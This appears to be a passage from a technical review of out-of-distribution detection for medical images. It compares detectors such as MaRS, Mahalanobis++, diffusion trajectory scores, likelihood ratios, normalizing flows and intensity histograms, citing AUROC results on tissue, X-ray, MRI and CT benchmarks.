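4. The score is the Mahalanobis length of the residual:

MaRS(x) = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals of ID images. Suppose these residuals have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Residuals of (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) have squared lengths of 1 and 0.25, so plain reconstruction error treats the first image as more abnormal. MaRS instead gives them scores of 1 and 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, because the second image's residual lies in a direction in which ID residuals hardly vary.

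*MaRS* tested this idea on tissue. More than 90% of the variance of the ID residuals lay in fewer than a third of the directions. Relative to ID images, OOD images deviated 1.64 times as much in the remaining directions as in the main ones. The OOD images in this check were breast cells with a different stain. Plain reconstruction error already detects these almost perfectly, so the result shows little about harder cases.

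The tests used the MIDOG tissue splits from OpenMIBOOD and two other datasets. For chest X-rays, adults were ID and children were a covariate shift. For skin images, the ID data were non-melanocytic lesions, and the OOD data were melanocytic ones, which include moles and melanoma. The AUROCs, in percent, are averages over three runs:

| Detector | MIDOG covariate shift | MIDOG near-OOD | MIDOG far-OOD | Children's X-rays | Unseen skin lesions | Average |
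|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 46.7 | 48.9 | 62.7 | 71.6 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| ViM | 45.8 | 47.0 | 76.3 | 59.3 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Autoencoder, plain error | 86.5 | 77.8 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 50.9 | 81.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.9 | 80.1 | 100 | 90.6 | 57.4 | 83.8 |
| Linear residual | 92.1 | 82.9 | 100 | 92.9 | 57.3 | 85.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 92.6 | 83.8 | 100 | 93.1 | 57.2 | 85.3 |
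| MaRS | 93.4 | 83.4 | 100 | 94.0 | 59.2 | 86.0 |

Mahalanobis++ scales each feature vector to length one before measuring the distance to the nearest class mean. Its average AUROC is only 0.7 points below that of MaRS, and it is slightly better on MIDOG's near-OOD images. The difference in AUROC was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the test used three runs on each of the same five splits. Repeated runs on the same images are weak evidence that MaRS would also do better on new datasets. MaRS does have the practical advantage of not needing class labels, which Mahalanobis++ requires.

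The weighting accounts for most of the gain over plain reconstruction error, which averages 81.6%. The autoencoder may contribute little, since a linear projection with unweighted residuals reaches 85.0%. The comparison is inexact because MaRS uses features from before the transformer's final normalisation step, while the linear method usually uses features from after it.

None of the detectors reaches 60% on the unseen skin lesions. The in-distribution training set contains only 1,535 images of several lesion types, which gives a detector little basis for distinguishing what is normal. The frozen features detect scanner changes and children's X-rays well, but both are covariate shifts.

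The confidence-based detectors also do badly on frozen features. The researchers trained a single linear layer on these features to get class probabilities, but did not report its accuracy. ViM combines the linear residual with this layer's outputs. On MIDOG it does far worse than the residual alone, so the output term probably cancels a useful signal.

### The same tissue images with frozen and fine-tuned features

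Because *MaRS* and OpenMIBOOD use the same MIDOG splits, their results can be set side by side. Gutbrod and colleagues fine-tuned their network on breast cancer tissue from one scanner, while the transformer in *MaRS* stayed frozen. The AUROCs, in percent, are:

| Detector | Covariate shift, fine-tuned | Covariate shift, frozen | Near-OOD, fine-tuned | Near-OOD, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 58.0 | 90.9 | 61.6 | 80.1 |
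| Linear residual | 60.3 | 92.1 | 65.8 | 82.9 |
| ViM | 59.7 | 45.8 | 62.7 | 47.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.4 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 48.9 |

With nearest neighbours, frozen features are 33 points better than fine-tuned ones on covariate shift (here, a new scanner) and 18 points better on near-OOD images. The differences are almost the same with the linear residual. This fits the collapse argument, since information that identifies the scanner doesn't help a network trained on tissue from only one scanner.

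The near-OOD difference may also come from scanners. Five of the seven near-OOD sets have a different scanner or stain as well as a different tumour type. If nearest neighbours on frozen features reached 90.9% on those five, as they did on covariate shift, an average of 80.1% over all seven would mean an average of about 53% on the two sets where only the tumour type changes. *MaRS* doesn't report results for each set, so this is a guess.

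The fine-tuned network also retains scanner information in its earlier layers, and MDSEns used that information to flag new scanners almost perfectly. If fine-tuning caused a collapse here, it mainly affected the final features, which most detectors use.

The two studies also differ in architecture and image preparation, so fine-tuning may not be the cause. Transformers usually take images much larger than MIDOG's 50 × 50 pixel crops, and enlarging the crops could make small differences between scanners easier to detect. Hyperparameter tuning probably does not explain the nearest-neighbour result, because it favoured the fine-tuned network. Gutbrod and colleagues chose k with OOD validation images, while *MaRS* used default settings.

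To settle the question, researchers would have to fine-tune one pretrained network on the MIDOG training crops and save copies during training. They would then run the same detectors on the frozen original and every copy, with identical crops and several random seeds. If the collapse argument is right, detection of new scanners from the last features should get worse as fine-tuning continues, while detection of new tumours on the same scanner should hold steady or improve.

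A drop would still not prove that the single domain caused it, because any long training run could overwrite pretrained features. As a control, the researchers could fine-tune another copy on tissue from several scanners to predict both the scanner and the cell type, which should encourage the model to preserve scanner information. If this copy also lost its ability to detect a scanner it had never seen, something other than training on a single domain would have to explain the loss.

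### ImageNet features without medical training

Frozen features also do well when there are no diagnostic classes. *MedIAnomaly* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared thirty methods that learn from normal images to flag abnormal ones. Some are self-supervised methods built for this purpose. CutPaste, for example, cuts a patch from a normal image, pastes it elsewhere, and trains a network to recognise the result. AnatPaste does the same with more realistic artificial lesions, which it places inside the lungs on chest X-rays.

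For comparison, Cai and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights, left it unchanged, and fitted a Gaussian to its features of normal images. The Gaussian is the simplest density model one can fit to features, and flows are a more flexible choice. They fitted the same kind of Gaussian to the features of CutPaste, AnatPaste and MSC, a method that starts from the ImageNet ResNet-18 and adapts it to the normal images. The AUROCs, in percent, are:

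| Abnormal images | Fixed ImageNet ResNet-18 | CutPaste | AnatPaste | MSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with lung opacity | 87.0 | 68.2 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Chest X-rays with 14 kinds of finding | 67.4 | 57.0 | 71.0 | 63.2 |
| Brain MRI with tumours, mixed sources | 97.2 | 92.6 | 95.1 | 97.3 |
| Retinal photographs with glaucoma | 80.5 | 63.0 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Skin lesions other than moles | 71.7 | 73.3 | 80.7 | 74.2 |
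| Tissue with tumour cells | 73.2 | 41.3 | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| Brain MRI with tumours, BraTS | 72.8 | 53.4 | 73.7 | 62.5 |
| Average | 78.5 | 64.1 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

The unchanged network has the highest average of the four, although AnatPaste beats it on four of the seven datasets. AnatPaste does better on both chest X-ray sets, which is unsurprising because its artificial lesions imitate lung disease. The unchanged network is clearly better on tissue and retinal photographs, where real abnormalities look different from these lesions.

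Adapting the ImageNet weights helped little. MSC lowered the average by almost four points and cut the result on tissue from 73.2% to 58.0%. MSC uses no disease labels, so features can get worse even without the supervised training that Yang and colleagues blame. Another method, PANDA, pulls the features of normal images towards a common centre. It penalises changes to the pretrained weights to reduce the risk that the network maps every image, including abnormal ones, to the same point. PANDA averaged 79.6%, compared with 78.7% for the unchanged ResNet-152 it started from.

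ImageNet features also improved reconstruction methods on some datasets. An autoencoder scored by pixel error had an AUROC of 36.8% on tissue. When Cai and colleagues instead trained and scored it by comparing the ImageNet features of the original and reconstructed images, the AUROC rose to 76.1%. It also rose from 67.5% to 87.5% on chest X-rays with lung opacity, but fell from 74.5% to 68.4% on skin lesions.

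In the mixed-source brain dataset, the normal and tumour scans come from partly different collections, and brightness alone separates them with an AUROC of 80.4%. The high scores of 97% may therefore reflect the source of the scans as well as the tumours.

The skin result is better than the one in *MaRS*, which used closely related images. Cai and colleagues used 6,705 images of moles as ID data, while *MaRS* used a small mixture of other lesions and included moles among the OOD images. Frozen features may work better when the ID data are one large, fairly uniform class, although the networks also differ.

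### Pretraining data and feature geometry

Pretrained networks aren't interchangeable. Janiak and colleagues applied Mahalanobis detectors to more than twenty pretrained or fine-tuned networks, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and five sets of natural images as OOD. They follow the original OpenOOD protocol, in which FPR@95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted at a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. The average rates, in percent, are:

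| Network | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-1K only | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21K only | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| Larger ViT, ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | 25.3 | 26.9 |
| EVA02, not fine-tuned | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| EVA02, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | 37.6 | 40.3 |
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 33.8 | 41.4 |

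Fine-tuning on the ID data lowered the ViT's plain Mahalanobis error from 53.2% to 35.7%. This seems to contradict the collapse argument, but Yang and colleagues expect little collapse on ImageNet because its thousand classes cover many domains. The OOD sets are also mostly ordinary photographs of other subjects, so the task resembles detecting unseen classes within a domain, which fine-tuning also improved in Yang and colleagues' tests.

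Much of the apparent benefit depends on the detector. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, the ViT improves only from 39.8% to 37.6%. A researcher who tried only the plain distance could conclude that the ImageNet-21K features were poor, even though they already work well with the relative distance. The reverse is true for DINOv2, where the plain distance is clearly better.

To explain these differences, Janiak and colleagues describe the ID features with two numbers. The local intrinsic dimensionality, m, estimates how many independent directions the features occupy around a typical image. For one image, with r_j the distance to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

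m = −1 / [(1/k) Σⱼ log(r_j / r_k)]

They use k = 50 and average over images. If the features lay on a flat sheet, m would be about 2, however many features the network computed. The other number is the spectral slope, s, which describes how quickly the variance within classes falls, on a logarithmic scale, from the most variable direction to the least variable one. The product m · |s| can be computed without OOD images, and across the networks it correlated strongly with how well the Mahalanobis detectors worked.

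They then changed the geometry without retraining the network by rescaling each feature vector:

φ(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 scales them all to length one, as in Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, a vector of length 9 shrinks to length 3 and keeps its direction. β is chosen by computing m · |s| for a range of β values and taking the value at the most pronounced turning point. Over twelve networks, choosing β this way lowered the average FPR@95 from 37.2% to 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for β = 1.

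The turning point can be a peak or a trough, depending on the network. The product is therefore a useful guide, but it doesn't explain why one representation detects OOD images better than another. Janiak and colleagues note that a correlation across networks doesn't necessarily determine the best setting within one network. They didn't test medical images, and a medical dataset may have only two classes, each of which may contain several kinds of abnormality.

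*MaRS* shows that scaling also matters for medical features. Taking the features after the transformer's final normalisation step improved Mahalanobis++ and the linear residual but made MaRS worse. The MaRS score depends on differences in variance between directions, and the normalisation step evens these out.

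## Density models trained on ImageNet or built on pretrained features

Cai and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the features that a network pretrained on ImageNet extracted from medical images. Researchers have also trained the density model itself on photographs, and have used a model of photographs as a reference for a model of medical images.

### From removing noise to detecting unfamiliar images

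The models trained on photographs are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. One training step works as follows:

1. The training program picks an image x₀ and a random noise level t.
2. It draws Gaussian noise ε and mixes it with the image:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + σ_t · ε

As t grows, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and σ_t² = 1 − ᾱ_t, so the mixture changes from a clean image to pure noise.

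3. The network takes x_t and t and computes an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t).
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖².

To generate a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

The noise estimate also contains information about density. The best possible estimate is −σ_t times the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the density of images at noise level t. The gradient points in the direction that increases log density fastest. A diffusion model can therefore provide a likelihood, but it fails in the same way as other pixel-level models. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 9.1% for detecting images of house numbers.

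Detectors can also use reconstruction error. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes one built on PixCell-1024, a large diffusion model for pathology images. The detector adds a fixed amount of noise to a tissue patch, removes it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Removing the noise can take many passes through the network.

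Heng and colleagues avoid the reconstruction by studying the path from the image to noise:

1. The diffusion model moves the test image towards pure noise in ten steps. The steps are deterministic, and each uses the network's noise estimate.
2. The detector records how large the estimates are, which measures how fast the image changes, and how much they change from step to step, which measures how curved the path is.
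3. It summarises these records in one number or six.
4. It computes the same numbers for ID training images and fits a small density model to them. It flags the new image if its numbers have a low density.

Only the last step uses ID images, so one diffusion model can serve many different tasks.

The theory behind the method is incomplete. Heng and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two image distributions is a weighted sum of the squared differences between their noise estimates along the path. The theorem requires a separate noise estimator for each distribution, but the detector uses only one, usually trained on a third distribution. They justify using a single estimator by observing that one network turns images from unfamiliar datasets into something close to Gaussian noise.

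For Gaussian data with mean a and variance 1, the path's speed and curvature at time t both have size |a| · e^(−t). These sizes differ between means of 1 and 3 but are the same for means of 3 and −3. For the same reason, the one-number version of the detector can't tell CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives (AUROC 50.0%). The six-number version keeps the signs and reaches 99.4%.

Over twelve pairs of photograph datasets, the six-number detector averaged an AUROC of 85.0% with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, 93.1% with one trained on celebrity faces, and 50.1% with random weights. Most of the faces model's lead came from the pairs that included faces. The ImageNet average rose to 94.2% when only one dataset in a pair had blur from resizing, the flaw that Bomatter and colleagues describe. Heng and colleagues also warned that models trained on photographs may not suit medical images.

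### ImageNet against medical training images

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tested that warning in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, on datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images, and on COVID-19 X-rays. Their near-OOD images come from the same dataset as the ID images but belong to withheld classes. In the pneumonia dataset, healthy chest X-rays are ID and those showing pneumonia are OOD. Their far-OOD images come from the other datasets.

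They use five noising steps and combine speed and curvature in one number:

s(x) = ‖Σₜ ε_θ(x_t, t)‖ᵖ + ‖Σₜ ∂ε_θ(x_t, t)/∂t‖ᵖ

Here ‖·‖ is the p-norm, a measure of a vector's length, with p = 3. They fit a one-dimensional density to the values of s for ID validation images and flag images whose s has low density. An image can therefore be flagged for an unusually small s as well as an unusually large one.

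To measure the effect of the training data, they kept the method and changed what the diffusion model had learned from. The near-OOD AUROCs, in percent, are:

| Training images of the diffusion model | Unseen blood-cell classes | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.7 | 45.6 |
| Blood cells | 88.6 | 73.8 |
| Colon tissue | 89.6 | 86.8 |
| All colour sets in MedMNIST | 77.5 | not tested |
| All greyscale sets in MedMNIST | not tested | 59.7 |

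The ImageNet model is about 30 points worse than the colon-tissue model on blood cells and 41 points worse on pneumonia, where it falls below chance. The colon-tissue model even does better on blood cells than the model trained on them, but only by one point, and Abdi and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated runs.

The colon-tissue model, trained on about 90,000 images, has a clearer advantage when target images are scarce. Abdi and colleagues compared it with models trained on increasingly large subsets of the blood-cell images. It beat every model trained on fewer than about 10,000 images, the point at which the blood-cell model began to catch up. A hospital with a few thousand in-distribution images might therefore do better to use a diffusion model trained on images from another medical field than to train its own.

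The table doesn't show why ImageNet does so badly. Abdi and colleagues conclude that general image statistics don't capture the patterns that matter in medical images. But ImageNet is also far more varied than a set of colon-tissue patches, and variety itself seems to hurt, since pooling the colour sets of MedMNIST lowered the blood-cell result from 89.6% to 77.5%. The researchers suggest that mixed training data flattens the curves the score depends on. Training a diffusion model on a uniform set of photographs, such as faces, would help separate the two explanations.

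Near-OOD detection with an ImageNet model is weak on photographs too. In Heng and colleagues' tests, the ImageNet model scored 58.0% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100, close to its result on blood cells. Training on CIFAR-10 raised the score only to 60.4%, whereas training on blood cells raised the blood-cell result by 29 points. The ablation on medical images covers only near-OOD images, so an ImageNet model might still detect the wrong kind of scan.

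The 86.8% for pneumonia is also in some doubt. Abdi and colleagues say they used a kidney-tissue model for greyscale images in their main results, but those results include the same 86.8% that they report for the colon-tissue model in the ablation.

One model per image type, reused without retraining, averaged 83.3% on near-OOD images, compared with 77.8% for models retrained on each ID set. On far-OOD images, the retrained models did better, averaging 98.3% against 93.7%. The likelihood of a Glow flow averaged 56.3% on near-OOD and 35.4% on far-OOD images. The trajectory score took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a diffusion model that reconstructed the image in 100 passes. Unlike reconstruction, the score doesn't show where in an image the abnormality lies. Because it uses norms, it could also fail to detect negatives, such as an X-ray stored with black and white swapped.

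### A model of general images as a reference

A model of photographs can also correct the likelihood from a model of ID images. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, started from the observation that Glow models rank images by likelihood in largely the same order, whatever their training data. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and Tiny Images, a very large and varied collection of small photographs. The rank correlation between the likelihoods was above 0.96 for every pair of models.

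Most of this agreement comes from small-scale patterns, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which also raised the likelihoods in Kirichenko and colleagues' flows. A Glow model that processed only separate 8 × 8 pixel patches ranked images nearly the same way as the full model, with a correlation above 0.95. The type of network also contributes. When a Glow model trained on images of clothes used fully connected layers instead of convolutions, it fitted the clothes worse but separated them from handwritten digits better, with an AUROC of 81% instead of 15%.

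If two models share the part of the likelihood that comes from small-scale patterns, subtracting one from the other removes it:

r(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_g(x)

The model p_in is trained on the ID images and p_g on the general images. A low value of log p_in − log p_g marks an image as OOD. Suppose p_in gives a chest X-ray a log-likelihood of −5,000 and a blurred knee X-ray −4,000, because blur makes pixels easy to predict. The knee therefore looks more normal by raw likelihood. If p_g gives them −5,300 and −3,900, the differences are 300 and −100, so the knee is ranked as more likely to be OOD.

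This is close to the ideal ranking that Li and colleagues describe, p(x | OOD) / p(x), with the general model in place of the unknown OOD density. The method therefore assumes that OOD images are distributed roughly like general images.

On photographs, the correction worked well for images that differed clearly from the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and Tiny Images as the general data, the AUROC rose from 8.8% to 93.9% for house numbers, but only from 51.7% to 66.8% for CIFAR-100. The two models also need the same architecture. When Schirrmeister and colleagues used a PixelCNN++ as the reference for a Glow model, the AUROC for house numbers was 16.6%. The two kinds of network treat small-scale patterns differently, so much of the patterns' effect remains after the subtraction.

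This method also uses general images for pretraining. The researchers started the ID model from the weights of the Tiny Images model and fine-tuned it. In their learning curves, the fine-tuned models needed less than a fifth of the training to detect OOD images better than fully trained models that had started from scratch. Longer training alone doesn't explain the gain, because on CIFAR-100, starting from Tiny Images gave an AUROC about 6 points higher than training on CIFAR-100 for twice as long. Fine-tuning probably helps because the model stays similar to its reference, so more of their shared bias cancels.

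Schirrmeister and colleagues ran one medical test. They took one type of MRI scan from the BraTS brain tumour data as ID and the other three types as OOD:

| Detector score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 53.3 |
| Ratio to a model of Tiny Images | 68.3 |
| Ratio to a model of all four types of BraTS scan | 78.3 |

Photographs help here even though they look nothing like MRI scans, which supports the idea that the two share small-scale statistics. The medical reference helps more, but its training data included the three types of scan that the detector had to reject. A hospital could build such a reference only if it already had examples of the unsuitable images, much as it would need them for outlier training. The test also involves no unseen disease. Changing the MRI type alters the contrast of the whole brain, so the result is weak evidence that the method would detect a small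 lesion.

### A flow on classifier features

Subtracting a reference removes small-scale patterns after the model has learned them. Fitting the density to a network's features removes much of the pixel detail beforehand. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, combined a RealNVP flow with a ResNet-18 classifier:

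1. The classifier processes an image in five stages. The detector averages each stage's activations over the image, joins the results into one vector and scales it to length one.
2. A flow with four coupling layers learns the density of these vectors for ID images, while the classifier stays frozen.
3. For a new image, the log-likelihood of its vector is the score, and a low value marks the image as OOD.

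The Mahalanobis distance assumes that features form Gaussian clusters. A flow can fit curved or lopsided shapes, at the cost of many more weights.

Although Lotfi and colleagues call their classifiers pretrained, they mean trained on the ID medical task. In the MedMNIST test, the classifier had learned to tell apart eleven organs on abdominal CT slices. In MedOOD, a benchmark the researchers assembled themselves, a 3D version of the network had learned to separate high-grade from low-grade brain tumours, using 274 T1-weighted MRI scans. They mention no ImageNet stage for either, so their results concern the choice of density model rather than the benefit of general images. The AUROCs, in percent, are:

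| Detector | MedMNIST | MedOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Flow on features from five stages | 93.8 | 84.6 |
| ViM | 88.1 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.5 | 46.6 |

The lead over ViM is statistically significant on both benchmarks, but it may not come entirely from the flow, because the flow uses all five stages while ViM uses only the last features and the logits. The comparison left out MDSEns, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector that ranked first on OpenMIBOOD. Lotfi and colleagues also selected the version of each flow to keep by its AUROC on OOD validation images, which were breast ultrasound for MedMNIST and T2-weighted MRI for MedOOD.

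The MedMNIST average pools all the OOD images, about two-thirds of which aren't CT. The flow separated tissue, skin, retinal and blood-cell images perfectly from the in-distribution images, and chest X-rays almost perfectly. It did worse on the same abdominal organs seen from another direction, with 78.2% for coronal slices and 85.8% for sagittal slices.

MedOOD has the same pattern:

| Kind of shift from T1-weighted scans of adults with brain tumours | Average AUROC (%) |
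|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine | 100 |
| Other MRI types, or CT | 94.4 |
| Simulated artefacts and processing errors | 91.0 |
| Children, or patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 70.3 |
| Other brain diseases, or healthy brains | 68.4 |

For stroke patients, the AUROC was 59.0%. More than half of the ID test scans came from a hospital that supplied no training data. Flagging those scans counts as an error, so this test is harder than one where every ID image comes from a familiar source. Lotfi and colleagues also found that the last two stages alone worked best for changes of disease and population, although all five worked best overall. This fits the evidence from tissue images that early layers mostly detect changes in how an image was made.

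### Likelihood in representation space

Ding, Aleksandraus and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, make a more general case for this approach. They argue that likelihood fails on pixels because of the pixels, and that it works when the density model is accurate and the features group images by content. Their density model is a diffusion model trained on feature vectors z instead of images. It converts a vector to noise along a continuous path with velocity f, and the likelihood follows from

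log p₀(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f(z(t), t) dt

Here p₁ is the known density of the noise. The divergence ∇·f measures how fast nearby points spread apart along the path, so the integral replaces the determinant used in an ordinary flow.

Their encoders had learned from different kinds of images, so these experiments do test general pretraining. For the medical test, they used PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue patches, with tumour-free patches as ID and patches containing tumour as OOD. They compared DINO, a transformer trained without labels on ImageNet, with two transformers trained without labels on pathology images. The AUROCs, in percent, are:

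| Detector | DINO (ImageNet) | Pathology-SSL | UNI (pathology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 60.8 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Residual | 61.1 | 75.8 | 89.1 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 61.3 | 81.5 | 89.4 |

Changing the encoder from DINO to UNI adds about 28 points, while the three detectors score within about one point of each other with either encoder. Encoder size can't explain the gap, because Pathology-SSL is a smaller transformer than DINO and still does far better. ImageNet features can score above 61% on tissue. Cai and colleagues' Gaussian reached 73.2% on tissue with tumour cells using a fixed ImageNet ResNet-18, though on differently prepared images.

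On photographs, the likelihood was competitive but depended heavily on the encoder. With ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data, it averaged 95.2% using a supervised vision transformer, ahead of the residual score (92.9%) and nearest neighbours (92.5%). Using a convolutional ResNet-50, it averaged 83.2%, behind nearest neighbours (89.7%). Ding and colleagues suspect that the density is harder to estimate for convolutional networks because they have more features.

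Ding and colleagues, who tested one encoder, DINOv2, on ImageNet, also found that models with a better fit to the ID features detected OOD images better. This does not always hold, as Zhang and colleagues' two models of clothes showed. Even an accurate density model cannot recover a difference that the encoder has discarded, and the results with DINO on tumour tissue may be an example.

### ImageNet as a starting point for medical diffusion models

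The diffusion model that did so badly on blood cells was trained only on ImageNet. A model can also start from ImageNet weights and then be trained on medical images. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026) studied how this affects image generation. They trained diffusion models on 530,534 CT and MRI slices from RadImageNet, starting from either random or ImageNet weights. Their main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

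| Diffusion model | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, 131 million weights | 55.5 | 36.5 |
| Pixels, 459 million weights | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Pixels, 952 million weights | 47.9 | 32.8 |
| Compressed codes, 675 million weights | 19.1 | 16.4 |

The gain from ImageNet pretraining is smaller for the model that works on compressed codes, probably because the compressor had already been trained on photographs. More medical images could not easily replace ImageNet pretraining. The smallest model scored 42.5 with ImageNet weights and a quarter of the medical images, compared with 55.5 with random weights and all of the images (lower is better).

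Medical pretraining was less useful than ImageNet pretraining. For generating single brain MRI scans, a model pretrained on RadImageNet from random weights reached an FID of 36.7, compared with 31.7 for one that started directly from ImageNet weights. When the model had to generate four types of MRI scan together, starting directly from ImageNet weights gave an FID of 40.2. Adding an intermediate stage of training worsened the FID to 50.9 when that stage used single brain scans and to 75.4 when it used RadImageNet.

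FID normally uses a network trained on ImageNet, so it could favour models that were also pretrained on ImageNet. However, ImageNet pretraining also lowered the distance from 87.5 to 38.0 when Georgiou and colleagues measured it with 93 standard radiological image features instead. They attribute much of the benefit to spatial structure, which is how much more similar a network's features are for nearby patches than for distant ones. Across twelve models, this measure had an absolute correlation of 0.85 with FID. How well the features separated diseases did not predict FID.

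None of these experiments measures OOD detection, and Zhang and colleagues' million-image example showed that generating good samples doesn't guarantee it. Schirrmeister and colleagues' fine-tuned flows are the closest evidence that pretraining on general images helps a density model detect OOD inputs, but their learning curves come from photographs. Georgiou and colleagues already have pairs of medical diffusion models that differ only in their starting weights. Using both models in a pair to compute trajectory scores for ordinary scans and for scans showing a disease withheld from training would directly test how the starting weights affect OOD detection.

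## What tests on clinical scans measure: 3D scans, acquisition changes and artefacts

Most of the detectors so far worked on 2D images, usually alongside a classifier. Hospitals also produce many 3D scans, and a common task with these is segmentation, in which a network marks every point that belongs to a tumour or an organ. Researchers can score a segmentation network on many out-of-distribution scans too, because the network should mark nothing if the scan doesn't contain the tumour. They can therefore measure whether a shift harms the segmentation, as well as whether a detector flags it.

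### Thirteen shifts for two segmentation networks

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) trained and tested one network to mark lung nodules on 883 chest CT scans, and another to mark vestibular schwannomas (benign tumours of the nerve for hearing and balance) on 239 brain MRI scans. For the OOD scans, they used public collections with different scanners, patients or body regions, and added artificial faults such as motion blur.

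The comparison covers six detectors. Four use the segmentation network's uncertainty, from plain entropy to G-ODIN, a variant of ODIN that changes the network's last layer. SVD condenses the network's features for a whole scan into a short list of numbers and measures the distance to the nearest training scan. MOOD-1 is a separate network that learns to mark artificial patches pasted into normal scans, following the winning entry in the 2022 Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge.

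The table gives the percentage of OOD scans that each detector missed at a threshold that kept 95% of ordinary scans. The histogram is a simple baseline that Vasiliuk and colleagues added. "Overlap" is the segmentation network's Dice score as a percentage. This score is twice the volume that the network and the experts both marked, divided by the sum of the volumes each marked. On ordinary test scans, it was 50% for CT and 92% for MRI.

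| Shift | Overlap | Histogram | SVD | MOOD-1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT: other scanners | 18 | 88 | 89 | 73 | 83 |
| CT: COVID-19 | 0 | 54 | 75 | 51 | 87 |
| CT: liver | 3 | 51 | 13 | 56 | 78 |
| CT: head | 21 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 56 |
| CT: elastic distortion | 13 | 15 | 37 | 16 | 84 |
| CT: local image noise | 32 | 49 | 37 | 11 | 81 |
| MRI: other scanners | 89 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 89 |
| MRI: glioblastoma | 86 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 86 |
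| MRI: healthy brains | 85 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 85 |
| MRI: signal spikes | 83 | 0 | 36 | 88 | 73 |
| MRI: wrong resolution | 87 | 9 | 20 | 57 | 81 |
| MRI: motion | 91 | 0 | 58 | 73 | 91 |
| MRI: local image noise | 57 | 47 | 33 | 30 | 75 |

Averaged over CT and MRI, SVD missed 31% of OOD scans and MOOD-1 missed 38%. G-ODIN was the best of the uncertainty-based detectors but still missed 59%, compared with 95% for random guessing. The other three uncertainty-based detectors did worse than a check based only on whether the marked volume was unusually large or small, which missed about 70%.

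Some of the most damaging shifts were hard to detect. Changing the MRI scanner lowered the network's overlap score by 3 points, and the histogram flagged every scan, whereas changing the CT scanner lowered the score by 32 points and the histogram missed 88% of the scans. Some of the CT loss may come from differences in how radiologists marked nodules in the two collections, but the histogram would still give a hospital little warning of the change.

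Which detector looks best also depends on the test set and the measure used. MOOD-1 did best on local image noise, which resembles the artificial patches it was trained to find, but it missed 88% of MRI scans with signal spikes. On CT, it missed the fewest scans on average, but its AUROC of 70% was slightly below the volume check's 71%.

### What an intensity histogram picks up

The baseline, called Intensity Histogram Features, works without a neural network:

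1. It resamples every scan to the same voxel size (a voxel is a 3D pixel), clips extreme intensities and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1.
2. It computes the share of voxels in each of m intensity bins, which gives a vector e(x).
3. It reduces the vector with principal component analysis, keeping 99.99% of the variance. Call the result ẽ(x).
4. The score is the distance to the nearest training scan:

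S(x) = min ‖ẽ(x) − ẽ(x_train)‖

Suppose there are only three bins, and a chest scan in the training set has 50% dark, 40% medium and 10% bright voxels. Without step 3, another chest scan with 45%, 44% and 11% is at a distance of 0.06. An abdominal scan with less air, at 20%, 70% and 10%, is at a distance of 0.42. The histogram does not record where the voxels are, so turning a head scan upside down does not change its score. Graham and colleagues' transformer detected upside-down heads every time.

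On average, this baseline missed 25% of OOD scans, fewer than any of the six detectors. Its advantage came from MRI, where it missed 8% compared with SVD's 21%. On CT it missed 43%, about the same as SVD and more than MOOD-1's 36%.

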